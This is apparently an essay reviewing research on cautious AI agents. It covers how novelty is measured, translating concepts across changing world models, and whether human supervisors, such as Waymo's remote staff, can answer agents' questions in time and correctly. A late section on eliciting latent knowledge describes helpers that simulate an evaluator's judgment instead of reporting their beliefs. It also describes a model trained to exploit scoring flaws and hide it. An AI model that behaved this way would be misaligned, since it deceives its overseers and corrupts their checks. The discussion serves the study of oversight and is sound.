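None of these studies measures how useful a cautious agent remains as conditions move steadily further from its training. The walking robot would be a good first test, because Goel and colleagues trained its expert on motor torques from 35 to 100 per cent of normal. Researchers could train the agent at full torque, fix its stopping limit, then lower the torque 10 percentage points at a time. At each level they would record how often the agent stopped, what share of the steps it completed by itself, and how often it fell.

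Researchers could compare three versions of the agent. The first would keep its original boundary. The second would add the expert's actions after each handover to its demonstrations and retrain, as defenders of gradual widening propose. The third would never hand over, and would choose the action its candidate policies rated best on average. If the critics are right, the first version's share of the work should fall towards zero. If supervision solves the problem, the second should recover at each level after a modest number of handovers, and that number shouldn't keep growing. If judgment is enough, the third should keep walking at torques where the first has stopped.

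The researchers should score every run in three ways. The first lets an expert take over without penalty, the second deducts points for the expert's time, and the third provides no expert, so the robot has to stop safely by itself. An agent that looks excellent when expert help carries no penalty might be useless when no expert is available.

Novelty would be harder to measure on a single scale for agents that work on computers. *When Successful Strategies Fail* (2026) distinguishes weak novelty, such as a moved file that the agent can find by looking, from strong novelty, which overturns an assumption mid-task. For instance, a program might silently start behaving differently. Twenty moved files could disrupt an agent less than one such change, so counting changes would measure novelty poorly. The paper also separates changes in what the agent can see, how it can act, what it is allowed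 to do and how its actions behave, and an experiment could increase each kind separately.

Some of the tasks should also become impossible, as in the tests by Lv and colleagues. Suppose half do. An agent that declines exactly those tasks has done its job perfectly, but an agent that declines half of all tasks at random has the same coverage, even though its refusals are worthless.

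## What makes a case new when the world model changes

Whether nearly every case is new depends partly on how we describe the cases. Filan's example on AXRP is the length of the Bitcoin blockchain. If a kitchen robot included that length in its description of each burrito, every order would be new to it.

The total variation distance, which gives the upper bound on refusals in learning theory, has the same weakness. In the burrito shop's two months of orders, the distance was 0.2 because a fifth of the new orders were for jackfruit. If the shop adds an order number to each description, no number from last month appears again and the distance rises to 1. If it describes every order as "a burrito", the distance falls to 0. The customers eat the same food in all three versions. Splitting a category can never lower the distance and merging categories can never raise it, so a designer can change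 the bound a lot without any change in the world.

### Deciding which differences to ignore

Armstrong would ignore most such differences, but Filan raised a harder comparison between two things the system would never have met: a longer blockchain, which matters to almost nobody, and everyone on Earth losing consciousness, which matters enormously. Armstrong replied that people can easily tell which is relevant, but acknowledged that they use human judgment to do it.

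Filan asked how a programmer would write that judgment into code, since a capable system will know how long the blockchain is whatever its designers prefer. Armstrong would let the system know the length, but have it score each candidate extension of a value on several criteria together, including those he used to reject sudden reversals. This avoids listing every irrelevant feature in advance, but somebody still has to choose and weight the criteria.

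Designers can make such decisions without noticing. Armstrong's example is a programmer who tells a filter that list articles are more likely to be clickbait. Clickbait by definition attracts readers without being good for them, so this seemingly technical rule includes a judgment about what is good for readers. A designer who leaves the blockchain out of the description of a burrito has also made a judgment for the users. The judgment is sound for a kitchen, but the same omission would be a mistake in a system that manages Bitcoin payments.

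The philosopher Nelson Goodman posed the general problem with the invented word "grue". As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Goodman's Aesthetics* explains, an emerald is grue if people observe it before a certain date and it is green, or if they don't observe it by then and it is blue. "Bleen" swaps the colours. Every emerald that people have observed before the date is both green and grue. If a miner digs up a green emerald after the date, it is familiar to a learner that sorts emeralds by colour, but it is the first bleen emerald ever for a learner that sorts them into grue and bleen. Somebody who starts with "grue" and "bleen" has to mention the date to define "green", so we can't reject "grue" just because its definition mentions a date. Speaks (2006) discusses this symmetry in *Goodman's new riddle of induction*. Telling a learner to stay close to its examples doesn't solve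 the problem, because what counts as close depends on the words it starts with.

### How detail creates novelty

Extra detail can quickly make almost every case unfamiliar. If a system describes each case by a number of independent features, and each feature has a familiar value 95 per cent of the time, then every added feature makes it less likely that a case is familiar in all of them.

| Number of features | Cases in which all are familiar |
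|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 10 | 60% |
| 50 | 8% |
| 200 | 0.004% |

With 50 features, coverage is 0.95^50, or about 8 per cent. The same arithmetic made long plans look hard to finish, and in both cases it overstates the problem because features are rarely independent. If the 50 features come in ten groups of five that always change together, coverage is 0.95^10, or about 60 per cent.

A designer could also let the system accept a case with a few unfamiliar features. If it allows up to five unfamiliar features out of 50, its coverage rises from 8 to 96 per cent, even when the features are independent. But a burrito laced with botulinum might differ from the good ones in only one feature, so this system would probably serve it. A system that allows no unfamiliar features would refuse it, along with 92 per cent of harmless orders.

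A coarser description can leave out the important feature. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a neural network to recognise aeroplanes, cats and trucks. They tested whether a standard measure of distance between the network's internal features could separate pictures of dogs from pictures of those three classes. It scored 0.537, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The network had only needed to tell cats from vehicles, so it hadn't learned what distinguishes a cat from a dog.

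Leaving features out can also help. In tests on four networks trained with a much larger collection of photographs, Li and colleagues raised the average score by more than ten percentage points by keeping only the features most useful for detecting a particular kind of unfamiliar image. But they needed examples of those images to choose the features. In one network, the features that worked best for one collection made the measure worse at detecting two others. A designer who doesn't know what kind of novelty to expect can't choose features this way.

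A compressed description can also make a new case look familiar. A commenter in *Is there a ML agent that abandons it's utility function out-of-distribution* pointed out that an unfamiliar input may compress easily but end up at a different point than people would expect. The factory robot would then confidently mistake the new situation for a familiar one.

The usual definition of novelty leaves all these choices open. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) describes a detector as a score with a threshold, above which a case counts as out of distribution. The score compares the case with the training set, but it may use the raw input or a model's internal features, and these can lead to different results for the same case.

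### Two complete descriptions that disagree

Two descriptions that contain the same information can disagree about which cases are unusual. Many detectors estimate the density of the training data, which is how tightly the examples are packed around a given point, and flag cases where it is low. For example, half of a shop's past burritos might contain between 0 and 1 milligram of a preservative and the other half between 10 and 20 milligrams, with the doses spread evenly within each range. Measured in milligrams, the density is ten times as high at 0.5 as at 15. On a logarithmic scale, which stretches out small doses and squeezes large ones together, it is three times as high at 15 as at 0.5. A system that refuses low-density cases would refuse the 15-milligram burrito first on the milligram scale and the 0.5-milligram burrito first on the logarithmic scale, even though either measurement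 can be calculated from the other.

Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, proved that the problem is general. Under mild conditions, some reversible change of description can give the points almost any densities. If the data have at least two dimensions, such a change can swap the densities of an ordinary point and a strange one while leaving the overall distribution the same. The proof holds even for a perfect model of the true density, so more data would not help.

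They suggest comparing the density of ordinary cases with a guessed density for strange cases. If strange burritos are equally likely to contain any dose from 0 to 100 milligrams, the ratio of the two densities is 50 at 0.5 milligrams and 5 at 15. Changing the scale the shop uses multiplies both densities by the same factor, so the ratio stays the same. But the ratio depends on the guess. Someone who expected strange burritos to have very small doses would get different ratios, and the shop's ordinary orders couldn't show which guess was better.

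### When features that belonged together come apart

All of these choices can arise within a single world model. When the model changes, the features that defined a concept can stop occurring together. Armstrong and his colleagues call this *model splintering*. *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023) illustrates it with the old definition of death as the heart stopping. That definition worked because a stopped heart, permanent unresponsiveness and a decaying brain went together. Then surgeons learned to stop a patient's heart and restore circulation, and a police AI system using the old definition would have arrested the surgeons for murder. Doctors now generally use brain death instead, but a technology that could rebuild brains would force them to change the definition again.

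Physics has milder examples. Before relativity, physicists treated mass and energy as separate quantities, each with its own conservation law. Einstein showed that an object at rest has energy equal to its mass times the square of the speed of light. Newton's concept of mass also combined properties that relativity separates. An object's rest mass is the same for every observer, but the rest masses of two moving objects need not add up to the rest mass of the pair. Total energy divided by the square of the speed of light does add up, but it increases with speed. Physicists have used "mass" for both, though most now mean rest mass.

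At the speed of an airliner, rest mass and relativistic mass differ by less than one part in a trillion, so a weight limit from 1900 would allow the same suitcases under either definition. At 87 per cent of the speed of light, relativistic mass is twice rest mass. A conservative system could therefore keep using its old concept of mass for luggage and refuse only at extreme speeds, provided it could tell that the definitions diverge there.

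Temperature is harder because both of its successor concepts matter in ordinary life. On AXRP, Armstrong traced the everyday idea of hot and cold to the modern physical definition, which relates changes in energy to changes in entropy, and to the neuroscience of how people feel heat. On a cool morning, a metal park bench can feel colder than a wooden one at the same temperature. A system that had learned to keep benches "warm" from examples where both concepts gave the same result would need to know whether its users care about measured temperature or their comfort.

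Some concepts have no successor in the new world model. Armstrong sees no real modern version of the ancient Greek elements, although the old theory's prediction that a rock will sink in a pond still holds. Filan thought the loss was less complete, because he still calls things air and fire without trouble. Armstrong asked whether the gas on another planet would count as air. The old word still works in familiar surroundings, where a conservative system would use it anyway.

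Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* argues that an AI system will probably find a more efficient way to represent familiar things long before it discovers new physics. It might then know as much about diamonds as before but no longer have a single internal object that corresponds to a carbon atom. Any boundary that refers to that object would need to be translated.

### An automatic translation between models

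One way to produce such a translation comes from de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*. The old and new models each have a finite number of hidden states. An action moves the agent from one state to another with certain probabilities, and each state produces certain sensor readings. The method tries to match states that behave alike:

1. For each new state, it chooses the probabilities that this state corresponds to each of the old ones. It also chooses probabilities for translating in the other direction.
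2. It translates a new state into the old model, predicts the effect of an action there, and translates the result back. It compares this with what the new model predicts directly, then does the same in reverse.
3. It also compares the sensor readings that the two models predict.
4. It adjusts the translation probabilities to make the total mismatch as small as possible.

The value of a new state *s* is then the average value of the old states that it may correspond to:

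*V*(*s*) = Σ *P*(*o* | *s*) *U*(*o*),

where *U*(*o*) is the value of old state *o* and *P*(*o* | *s*) is the probability that *s* corresponds to it.

In de Blanc's example, an agent believes it is in a corridor of four squares and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can move left or right, and can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then discovers that the corridor has five squares. The table shows the best translation de Blanc's program found in ten runs. The last column applies this translation to a conservative boundary that covers only the first two old squares.

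| New square | Corresponding old square | Value, if the goal is the right-hand end | Chance of being inside the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 100% |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 100% |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally | 0 | 50% |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 0% |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0% |

The agent still wants to stand at the right-hand end. A conservative agent that needs 90 per cent confidence would keep using the first two squares and refuse the middle one until somebody told it more, which seems sensible. So changing the model doesn't have to make everything unfamiliar, and the translation shows which squares are in doubt.

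However, the translation loses some information. Converting the middle square to the old model and back returns the same square only 28 per cent of the time. The program also found several solutions that no small adjustment could improve, so another run might stop at a worse translation. According to de Blanc, the method is ad hoc and would need too much computation for large models. It also requires the agent's sensors and possible actions to stay the same.

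The method also can't classify a new state as "none of these", which would be a problem for a conservative system. Each new state's probabilities over the old states must add up to 100 per cent, so the method has to treat it as some mixture of them. If the fifth square were a trapdoor, the method would still match it with parts of the old corridor, and could give it a high value. A designer could partly fix this by rejecting any state whose best match is still poor, but would need to set a threshold for "poor".

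The method also compares states by how they behave rather than by why people care about them. A new model might distinguish a patient who agreed to an operation from one who did not, but predict the same actions and sensor readings for both. The mismatch then gives no reason to value the two cases differently.

### Boundaries that refer to nothing

Without a translation between the old world model and the new one, a boundary can fail for reasons unrelated to how cautious its designers meant it to be. Arbital describes a hypothetical machine with unlimited computing power whose goal is to make diamonds. Its designers know about atoms but not what atoms contain, so they represent carbon atoms as basic objects and tell the machine to count those bonded to four other carbon atoms. But carbon atoms are not basic objects in the real universe.

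The machine can consider only universes made of classical atoms, so the simplest explanation it can find for quantum experiments is that a gigantic computer is simulating quantum physics. It then tries to increase the number of diamonds outside the simulation. Nobody can easily predict what it would do in the real universe.

A cautious rule can fail just as badly as this machine, which is not conservative. Suppose a system may use only materials made of approved kinds of atom. Here are three ways to write that rule, and what each implies if a new world model has no objects classified as atoms.

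| The system accepts a material if | Result when there are no atoms |
|---|---|
| it contains atoms and all of them are approved | refuses everything |
| it contains no unapproved atom | accepts everything |
| approved atoms make up 100% of its atoms | undefined, because 0 is divided by 0 |

Under the old model, every material contains atoms, so the three rules give the same result for every material. Tests under that model therefore can't show which rule would be safe after the change. The first rule would refuse everything, as the critics predict, but the second would remove all protection, and no refusals would alert the owners to the problem.

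A system that stops to ask for help may have the same difficulty. Arbital describes a system whose definition of its programmers refers to carbon atoms. If its world model changes to contain only quantum fields, it may not be able to find any programmers to ask. The instruction to stop therefore can't depend on terms that might disappear. One option is to check separately whether each term in the boundary still picks out the original examples, and to stop automatically if any term doesn't.

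De Blanc also discusses avoiding the problem by defining goals in terms of sensor readings, which keep their meaning when the model changes. He finds this unsatisfactory because designers want to affect the world rather than the readings. A boundary defined by sensor readings would also accept the fake sandwich that fooled the camera, the scale and the person with the button.

### Describing the old examples again

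A change of model often changes how the system describes familiar things without changing the things. If the system's owners have kept the five original burritos, or detailed recordings of them, the system can describe each one in its new terms, keep the old label and learn a narrow rule again. It can't do this if they kept only the rule, because it has no examples to describe.

Describing known diamonds again under nuclear physics settles some new cases but not others. Every carbon atom has six protons, but the number of neutrons can vary. About 1 per cent of natural carbon has seven neutrons instead of six, so a collection of ordinary diamonds contains both kinds, and a conservative system would accept both without asking anyone. Carbon-14, which has eight neutrons, is radioactive and has practically vanished from ancient diamonds. It is therefore an open question whether a stone made of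 it counts as a diamond, and the system should ask.

Relabelling can also narrow a boundary by accident. If the new model records the exact composition of water, the system may detect that all five burritos were made with one city's water and start refusing burritos from anywhere else. Describing many other burritos that people ate without harm corrects this, because these will show that the water varied. The system therefore needs good records of ordinary cases as well as the original examples.

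Sometimes a new description turns a familiar thing into a borderline case. Arbital compares carbon-14 with the chimpanzee. Chimpanzees have some of the mental parts and abilities that people value in each other and lack others. Once people think of minds as collections of such parts, anyone who defines "person" that way has to decide whether a chimpanzee counts, even though chimpanzees haven't changed. Describing old examples of people more precisely can't settle that, because they all had every one of those parts.

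New kinds of things create a similar difficulty. Every death in old hospital records involved both a stopped heart and a brain that had stopped working, so even when those deaths are described in modern terms, they fit a definition based on the heart as well as one based on the brain. The records contain no case like that of a patient who recovers after surgeons stop her heart, so the system has to choose how to extend the concept of death to her case or refer it to somebody.

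The critics are therefore right that a change of model can suddenly reduce coverage, but the loss need not last for familiar things. A system with good records could relabel its old examples and recover much of its coverage without asking a supervisor about each case. It has no old examples of new kinds of things, so for those it has to wait for answers or use judgment. A single discovery often changes the description of familiar things and also makes new kinds of things possible. Nuclear physics, for example, gave diamonds a new description and let people build reactors.

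### Measuring similarity across changes of model

A measure of similarity that stayed reliable when the model changed could settle how much of the novelty is real. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, give part of the mathematics for one, by identifying concepts that are certain to have a translation. They consider two agents that make the same predictions about two parts of the world but may explain them with different concepts. A concept has a guaranteed translation if it meets two conditions:

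- Each part alone is enough to work out the concept's value.
- Once an agent knows that value, neither part gives further information about the other.

The temperature of a gas in a closed container approximately meets both conditions. An agent can measure the same temperature in either of two well-separated pockets of the gas, and once it knows the temperature, the motion of molecules in one pocket provides almost no information about their motion in the other. Any other agent that fully explains the connection between the pockets must therefore have enough information to work out the temperature, whatever terms it uses. Wentworth and Lorell also proved the converse, that only a concept with both properties has this guarantee.

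The theorem tolerates small errors. In one example, someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, then another 1,000 times, and notes which side came up more often in each batch. The two batches usually agree unless the coin is almost fair. The theorem guarantees that anyone who knows the bias has, on average, at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about which side came up more often in the first batch, compared with 1 bit for a pure guess.

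This is encouraging for concepts like temperature in physics, but some pairs of things have no useful concept that meets both conditions. The two agents must also agree about the relevant parts of the world, and new theories often change predictions. A concept can also be easy to translate but leave out what people need to know. If someone cuts a burrito in half, either half may be enough to identify the recipe, but examining one half won't reveal a lump of poison in the other. The guarantee would then cover "beef burrito" but not "safe to eat".

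Wentworth and Lorell point to evidence that people and AI systems often arrive at similar concepts. Children learn words from a handful of examples, and different neural networks seem to develop similar internal features. This makes a reliable measure of novelty more plausible, but existing measures still depend on the model. *Vendi Novelty Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) notes that some detectors that often perform best rely on assumptions about how a model arranges its features, and these may not hold for other models or datasets. It proposes a score based on diversity instead.

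Researchers could test a candidate measure of novelty on a past change of description. In October 2015, American hospitals switched to a system of diagnosis codes several times as detailed as the old one, while their patients' illnesses stayed much the same. A good measure should identify nearly the same patients as unusual under both systems. If most patients looked unfamiliar under the new one, the change would have come from the codes. The researchers could then add the first Covid-19 patients, whose disease neither system was designed to describe, and see whether the measure flagged them under both.

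A measure would need to pass both parts, because one that never flagged anyone would pass the first part perfectly. If a measure passed both and still showed the share of familiar cases falling steadily, critics would have good evidence that the novelty was in the world. A decline that disappeared whenever researchers changed the description would give no reason to expect paralysis.

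## Whether supervisors can answer in time and correctly

Asking a supervisor helps only if the supervisor has time to answer and the answers are right. Both conditions were built into the handover experiments, where a trained expert took over at once and knew how to continue. Gradually widening a general system's concept boundaries works only if the system asks less often as it learns and the answers stay reliable as the cases get stranger.

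Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, studied how often such a system has to ask. In each round, their agent faces a case and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. A round's payoff is the chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round, given that none has happened before. The agent tries to maximize the product of these payoffs, which is the chance of avoiding catastrophe in every round.

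Payoffs here are multiplied across rounds, rather than added as in most learning theory, so good rounds can't make up for a fatal one. Small risks also build up over many rounds, as they did over the steps of a long plan. With a payoff of 0.999 in every round, the agent has only about 1 chance in 22,000 of getting through 10,000 rounds. The agent can notice that no catastrophe has happened but not how close it came, so it never sees the payoffs and can learn only by asking.

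### Why a few questions may not be enough

Plaut and colleagues proved that, in general, an agent either keeps asking a mentor for help or, in the worst case, is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. This is true even if the mentor would never cause one and the agent knows in advance which cases it will meet.

The proof uses cases that are numbers between 0 and 1, and divides this range into many equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe and the other carries a tiny risk. Which action is safe changes from section to section without any pattern, so an answer about one section doesn't help with another.

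In an example with a million rounds and 10,000 sections, the wrong action carries an average 1 in 40,000 risk of catastrophe. An agent that asks 1,000 questions learns about at most 1,000 sections and has to guess in the rest. It will choose wrongly about 450,000 times, which leaves it about a 1 in 77,000 chance of avoiding catastrophe.

In this proof, the number of sections has to grow with the number of rounds, so the mentor's rule gets more complicated the longer the agent works. New fields usually share something with old ones, though, and an agent that can use what they share is in a much better position. Critics could say that real novelty is like the proof because each new field brings its own rules.

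### When questions can become rare

Plaut and colleagues also found conditions under which the agent's rate of asking goes to zero as the number of rounds grows, and so does its shortfall, which is the mentor's chance of getting through all the rounds minus the agent's.

The most important condition is again local generalization: what is safe in one case is nearly safe in similar ones. Let *m*(*x*) be the mentor's action in case *x*, and let *μ*(*x*, *a*) be the payoff of action *a* there. Then for any other case *x*′,

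|*μ*(*x*, *m*(*x*)) − *μ*(*x*, *m*(*x*′))| ≤ *K* × distance between *x* and *x*′,

where *K* is a fixed number. If *K* is 0.01 per milligram of preservative, an agent that treats a 9.5-milligram burrito as the mentor treated a 9-milligram one adds at most half a percentage point of risk.

The mentor must also follow one fixed rule, and the agent must know a family of rules that includes it. This family has to be simple enough to learn. It is simple enough if its Littlestone dimension, the number of mistakes an adversary can force on the best possible learner, is finite. The family of rules of the form "at least *t*" has an infinite Littlestone dimension, since an adversary can force any number of mistakes on a learner.

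A finite VC dimension is also enough if no kind of case can exceed a fixed multiple of its frequency in some fixed baseline. If that multiple is 100, a kind that makes up one in a million cases in the baseline can never make up more than one in 10,000. A kind missing from the baseline can never appear, which is a strong assumption in a changing world.

The agent decides when to ask by looking for its nearest neighbour among past cases:

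1. It uses the mentor's past answers to pick a rule that seems to match the mentor, and sees which action this rule proposes.
2. It finds the most similar case in which it asked and the mentor took that same action.
3. If even that case is more than a set distance away, it asks the mentor and copies the answer.
4. Otherwise it takes the proposed action. It also asks in a few rounds at random, to keep learning how the mentor decides.

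Suppose the mentor has served a burrito with 9 milligrams of preservative and thrown away one with 10.1, and the set distance is 0.5 milligrams. The agent now has a burrito with 10 milligrams. If its rule proposes serving the burrito, it has to ask, because the nearest one the mentor served differs by 1 milligram. If its rule proposes throwing the burrito away, it can go ahead, because the one the mentor threw away differs by only 0.1.

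This limits the harm from each mistake, because whenever the agent acts wrongly without asking, the mentor has chosen the same action in a case within the set distance. Each such mistake therefore raises the chance of catastrophe by at most *K* times that distance. If *K* is 1 and the distance is 0.001, fifty mistakes raise it by at most 5 percentage points.

In this first model, the agent only has to avoid catastrophe, and its choices are compared with the mentor's on the same cases. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) extended the result to an agent that also has to earn rewards, whose actions determine what it meets next, and which nobody resets after a mistake. The agent and the mentor start in the same situation, and each then faces the consequences of its own actions. A robot that drives into a river therefore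 loses credit for everything it can no longer do. If it were compared with the mentor on the same cases, it would look blameless from then on, because a mentor stuck in the river couldn't do anything either.

For this they also assume that copying the mentor's action from a similar situation leads to similar results. Specifically, the total variation distance between the two probability distributions over next situations is at most *K* times the distance between the starting situations. They prove that an agent guaranteed to avoid catastrophe in the simpler model will also earn nearly as much per round as the mentor in this one. Unlike Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent, this agent doesn't need a collection of world models that includes the true one.

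### A million rounds

The rate of asking can approach zero very slowly. The 2024 limit on questions grows as *T*^((4*n*+1)/(4*n*+2)), where *T* is the number of rounds and *n* is the number of dimensions (the separate quantities that describe a case). The 2025 limit grows more slowly, as *T*^((2*n*+1)/(2*n*+2)). The table gives both for a million rounds, ignoring constants and other factors.

| Dimensions | Questions, 2024 limit | Questions, 2025 limit |
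|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | 31,600 |
| 2 | 251,000 | 100,000 |
| 10 | 720,000 | 534,000 |
| 100 | 966,000 | 934,000 |

At 30 seconds per answer, a supervisor would need about 260 hours to answer 31,600 questions and more than two years of full-time work to answer 534,000. The 2025 limit would fall to one question per hundred rounds only after 100 million rounds with one dimension, or 10^44 with ten.

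These are upper limits for the worst case, and a real agent might ask far fewer questions. Plaut and colleagues also start their agent with no knowledge, and they expect that some initial data could improve the limits a great deal. Many real cases probably vary in fewer ways than their descriptions suggest. Still, ten quantities are too few to describe a burrito in much detail, let alone a patient, so the theorem gives little reason to expect that questions will become rare within a useful time.

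Novelty raises the limit on questions because it spreads the cases out. If all the cases fit in a region of width 1, unfamiliar cases lead to at most about 1,000 questions with one dimension and 285,000 with ten, again ignoring constants. Doubling the width raises these figures to 2,000 and 292 million. There are only a million rounds, so with ten dimensions the limit no longer rules out a question in every round.

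The questions continue as long as new kinds of case keep arriving. If 20 of every thousand orders a shop gets are unlike any it has seen before, it has to ask 20 questions per thousand orders, however long it has been open. If new kinds arrive faster, it has to ask more.

### Questions that arrive together

Driverless taxis offer some practical evidence, because they work in public and can ask remote staff for help. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reported in August that Waymo was deploying its taxis to 15 US cities, with more to follow, and that they kept meeting situations they were not prepared for. Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* reported that the company issued a recall in November over closed freeway lanes and manually controlled junctions. California had already banned the taxis from its freeways after several incidents, including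 one in which a car tried to pass a rolling police roadblock.

So new kinds of cases were still turning up after many millions of miles. These reports don't include the rate per mile, though, and a growing fleet can meet more new cases in total even if each car meets fewer.

Supervisors can also fall behind when many requests arrive at once. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco knocked out traffic lights across a large part of the city. Waymo's cars treat dark signals as four-way stops and crossed more than 7,000 of them that Saturday, but they sometimes sent staff requests to confirm that this was safe. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that a spike in these requests created a backlog, and that some of the late answers added to the traffic jams. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving vehicle safety, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an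 "operational management failure" rather than a software fault.

Waymo (2026) reported having about 70 remote staff on duty at any time in February, for a fleet of 3,000 cars. If each question takes 30 seconds, 70 people can answer 8,400 an hour. If every car asks once an hour, 25 people can handle the questions. If an emergency makes every car ask six times an hour, 18,000 questions arrive each hour and the backlog grows by 9,600 an hour. The theorems limit the total number of questions, but supervisors can still fall behind if too many arrive at once, which can happen when a single event makes the same case new to thousands of systems on the same afternoon.

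The cars' questions also depended on one another. Stanford CIS, a centre at Stanford's law school, noted that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have had to free them in a particular order. That is hard if they deal with each car separately.

Waymo responded by giving its cars information about power cuts, so that they can cross dark junctions more decisively. This supports the case for gradual widening, because thousands of questions were nearly the same and one update could resolve most of them. But the company had introduced the checks out of caution when its fleet was small, and was now adjusting them to suit a larger one. A company with overworked supervisors has a reason to loosen a boundary even if no one has learned that doing so is safe.

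### Supervisors who are wrong or undecided

A supervisor can answer promptly and still be wrong. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was picking up children with its red lights flashing. According to preliminary findings in the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car sent remote staff a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. A staff member in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out, though nobody was hurt.

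The car detected its own uncertainty, stopped and asked a clear question, as defenders of supervision want. The answer made things worse, even though school buses are not new. Seven companies that run autonomous vehicles have said that their systems would ignore dangerous advice, but *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, cites this incident as a reason to doubt that claim. A system that could reliably recognise wrong answers would also need to ask far fewer questions.

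Supervisors should make more mistakes when they have never met such a case either. Plaut and colleagues' guarantee doesn't help, because it compares the agent only with the mentor. If the mentor's payoff in unfamiliar rounds is 0.999, an agent can match the mentor perfectly and still be almost certain to cause a catastrophe within 10,000 such rounds. Plaut and colleagues say that high-stakes uses need a mentor who is almost always safe, and that it may be better not to use AI at all where no such mentor exists. For technology that nobody understands yet, they are conceding much of what the critics claim.

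Sometimes there is no right answer. The lawmakers in Hart's example had never decided whether a toy car was a vehicle, and a park keeper who has to rule on one might say yes on Monday and no on Friday. An agent that stores Monday's answer will apply it to every similar toy, so its policy depends on when it asked. Such inconsistency breaks the assumption that the mentor follows one fixed rule, as does the drift that many small approvals can cause.

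One remedy is to ask several people the same question separately. If each of five supervisors is equally likely to say yes or no, all five will agree only once in 16 times, so they will usually disagree, which shows that the matter is unsettled. The system could then keep refusing until someone with the authority to settle it does. Asking five people takes five times as much work, and the final decision may take as long as Congress took to decide about stolen aircraft.

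### Help from another AI system

An AI helper could answer questions faster than people can, and might know things they don't. If it understands the chemistry of a new preservative, it could tell the supervisor whether a burrito containing it is safe. This works only if the helper reports what it believes, and getting a system to do that is called the problem of eliciting latent knowledge.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) proved in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that a large class of training methods can't guarantee an honest helper, meaning one that gives the answer it considers most likely. An *evaluation simulator* instead gives the answer its evaluator would consider most likely.

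Suppose an evaluator trains a helper on 1,000 burritos, all of which a laboratory can test correctly. An honest helper and an evaluation simulator give the same 1,000 answers and get full marks. The next burrito contains a poison that the laboratory can't detect. The honest helper warns that it is dangerous, while the simulator calls it safe. A training method that uses only marks can't distinguish between the two helpers, so it may produce the wrong one. As in the number game, the rules "safe" and "the evaluator would judge it safe" both fit every label and give different answers only in new cases.

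The theorem shows only that training may produce a simulator, and it gives no probability. Friedl and colleagues have a stronger result for evaluators whose mistakes the helper can learn to predict. A helper then scores highest by repeating those mistakes, so every helper that performs as well as possible under all conditions is a simulator. Random mistakes needn't have this effect, because the helper can't predict them.

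A helper that simulates a supervisor's judgment gives her roughly the answer she would have reached anyway. She may work faster, but she will be no more accurate on the hard cases, and a second opinion that always agrees with hers could make her more confident.

The proof assumes that the evaluator and the helper divide the world into the same variables, and that each question refers clearly to one of them. Dropping this assumption would probably make the problem harder. Friedl and colleagues ask what would count as an honest answer if the question concerns something with no counterpart in the helper's world model, as can happen after an ontology shift.

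The assumption that training has no preference between equally capable helpers is easier to challenge. Real training methods favour some solutions over others, and reporting a belief may be easier or harder to learn than modelling an evaluator's errors. The theorem leaves this open. Another way to avoid the result is to look inside the helper, since the theorem covers only methods that judge a helper by its behaviour. Friedl and colleagues suggest that researchers use interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, to give better feedback.

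*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) points to earlier research that found, even without labels, patterns inside language models that track whether a statement is true. It proposes training a model under evaluators of varying quality, telling it how good each one is, and then asking for the answers an ideal evaluator would approve. But no ideal evaluator takes part in the training, so the model has to extrapolate from the imperfect ones, and several extrapolations could fit them equally well.

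*Split Personality Training* (2026) has more encouraging results. It trains a model to take on a second, honest persona that reports on what the model has been doing. The method was tested on a model that Anthropic had trained to exploit flaws in its scoring and to hide this, and the persona detected the behaviour with 96 per cent accuracy. It often listed the tricks even in an empty conversation, though it had not been trained to do so. This is good evidence that a model can have hidden knowledge that training brings out. However, the researchers could check the answers because they already knew what the model was hiding. The paper also accepts that some reliance on shortcuts is unavoidable when another model writes the training data.

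Better instruments can help where training can't. Friedl and colleagues use the example of Neptune, whose existence astronomers inferred from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus before Johann Galle saw it through a telescope in 1846. A laboratory test for the new poison would likewise let the evaluator catch a simulator's mistake. But someone would have to suspect the poison before developing the test, and nothing in a simulator's answers would raise that suspicion.

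### Measuring the questions and the answers

We could tell whether supervision can keep up by measuring how often a system asks its supervisors, and how often their answers are right, at increasing levels of novelty. The two have to be measured together because their effects multiply. The figures in this table are invented.

| Tasks | Questions per 100 tasks | Answers that are right | Wrong answers per 100 tasks |
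|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 2 | 99% | 0.02 |
| Partly new | 10 | 95% | 0.5 |
| Mostly new | 50 | 80% | 10 |

Here the system asks supervisors questions 25 times as often, and they give wrong answers 500 times as often. Each wrong answer can also become an example that the system applies to later cases. If a mistake loses 99 times what a success gains, a 95 per cent chance that the answer is right isn't enough by itself to justify acting.

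Robotaxi companies probably have the best data on how often systems ask for help. Senator Edward J. Markey's office asked seven companies for the number of help sessions per mile or per trip, and the share of sessions that changed how the vehicle drove. All seven refused to disclose how often their staff step in.

Even those figures would need sorting by novelty, which a company could do by comparing how many questions its cars ask per thousand miles during its first month in each new city. If the cars ask far fewer in the tenth city than in the second, what they learned has carried over. If the rate starts out the same in every city, the company is learning each place separately, much like the agent in the impossibility proof. The company would have to keep the same rules for asking throughout, because removing checks could also lower the rate.

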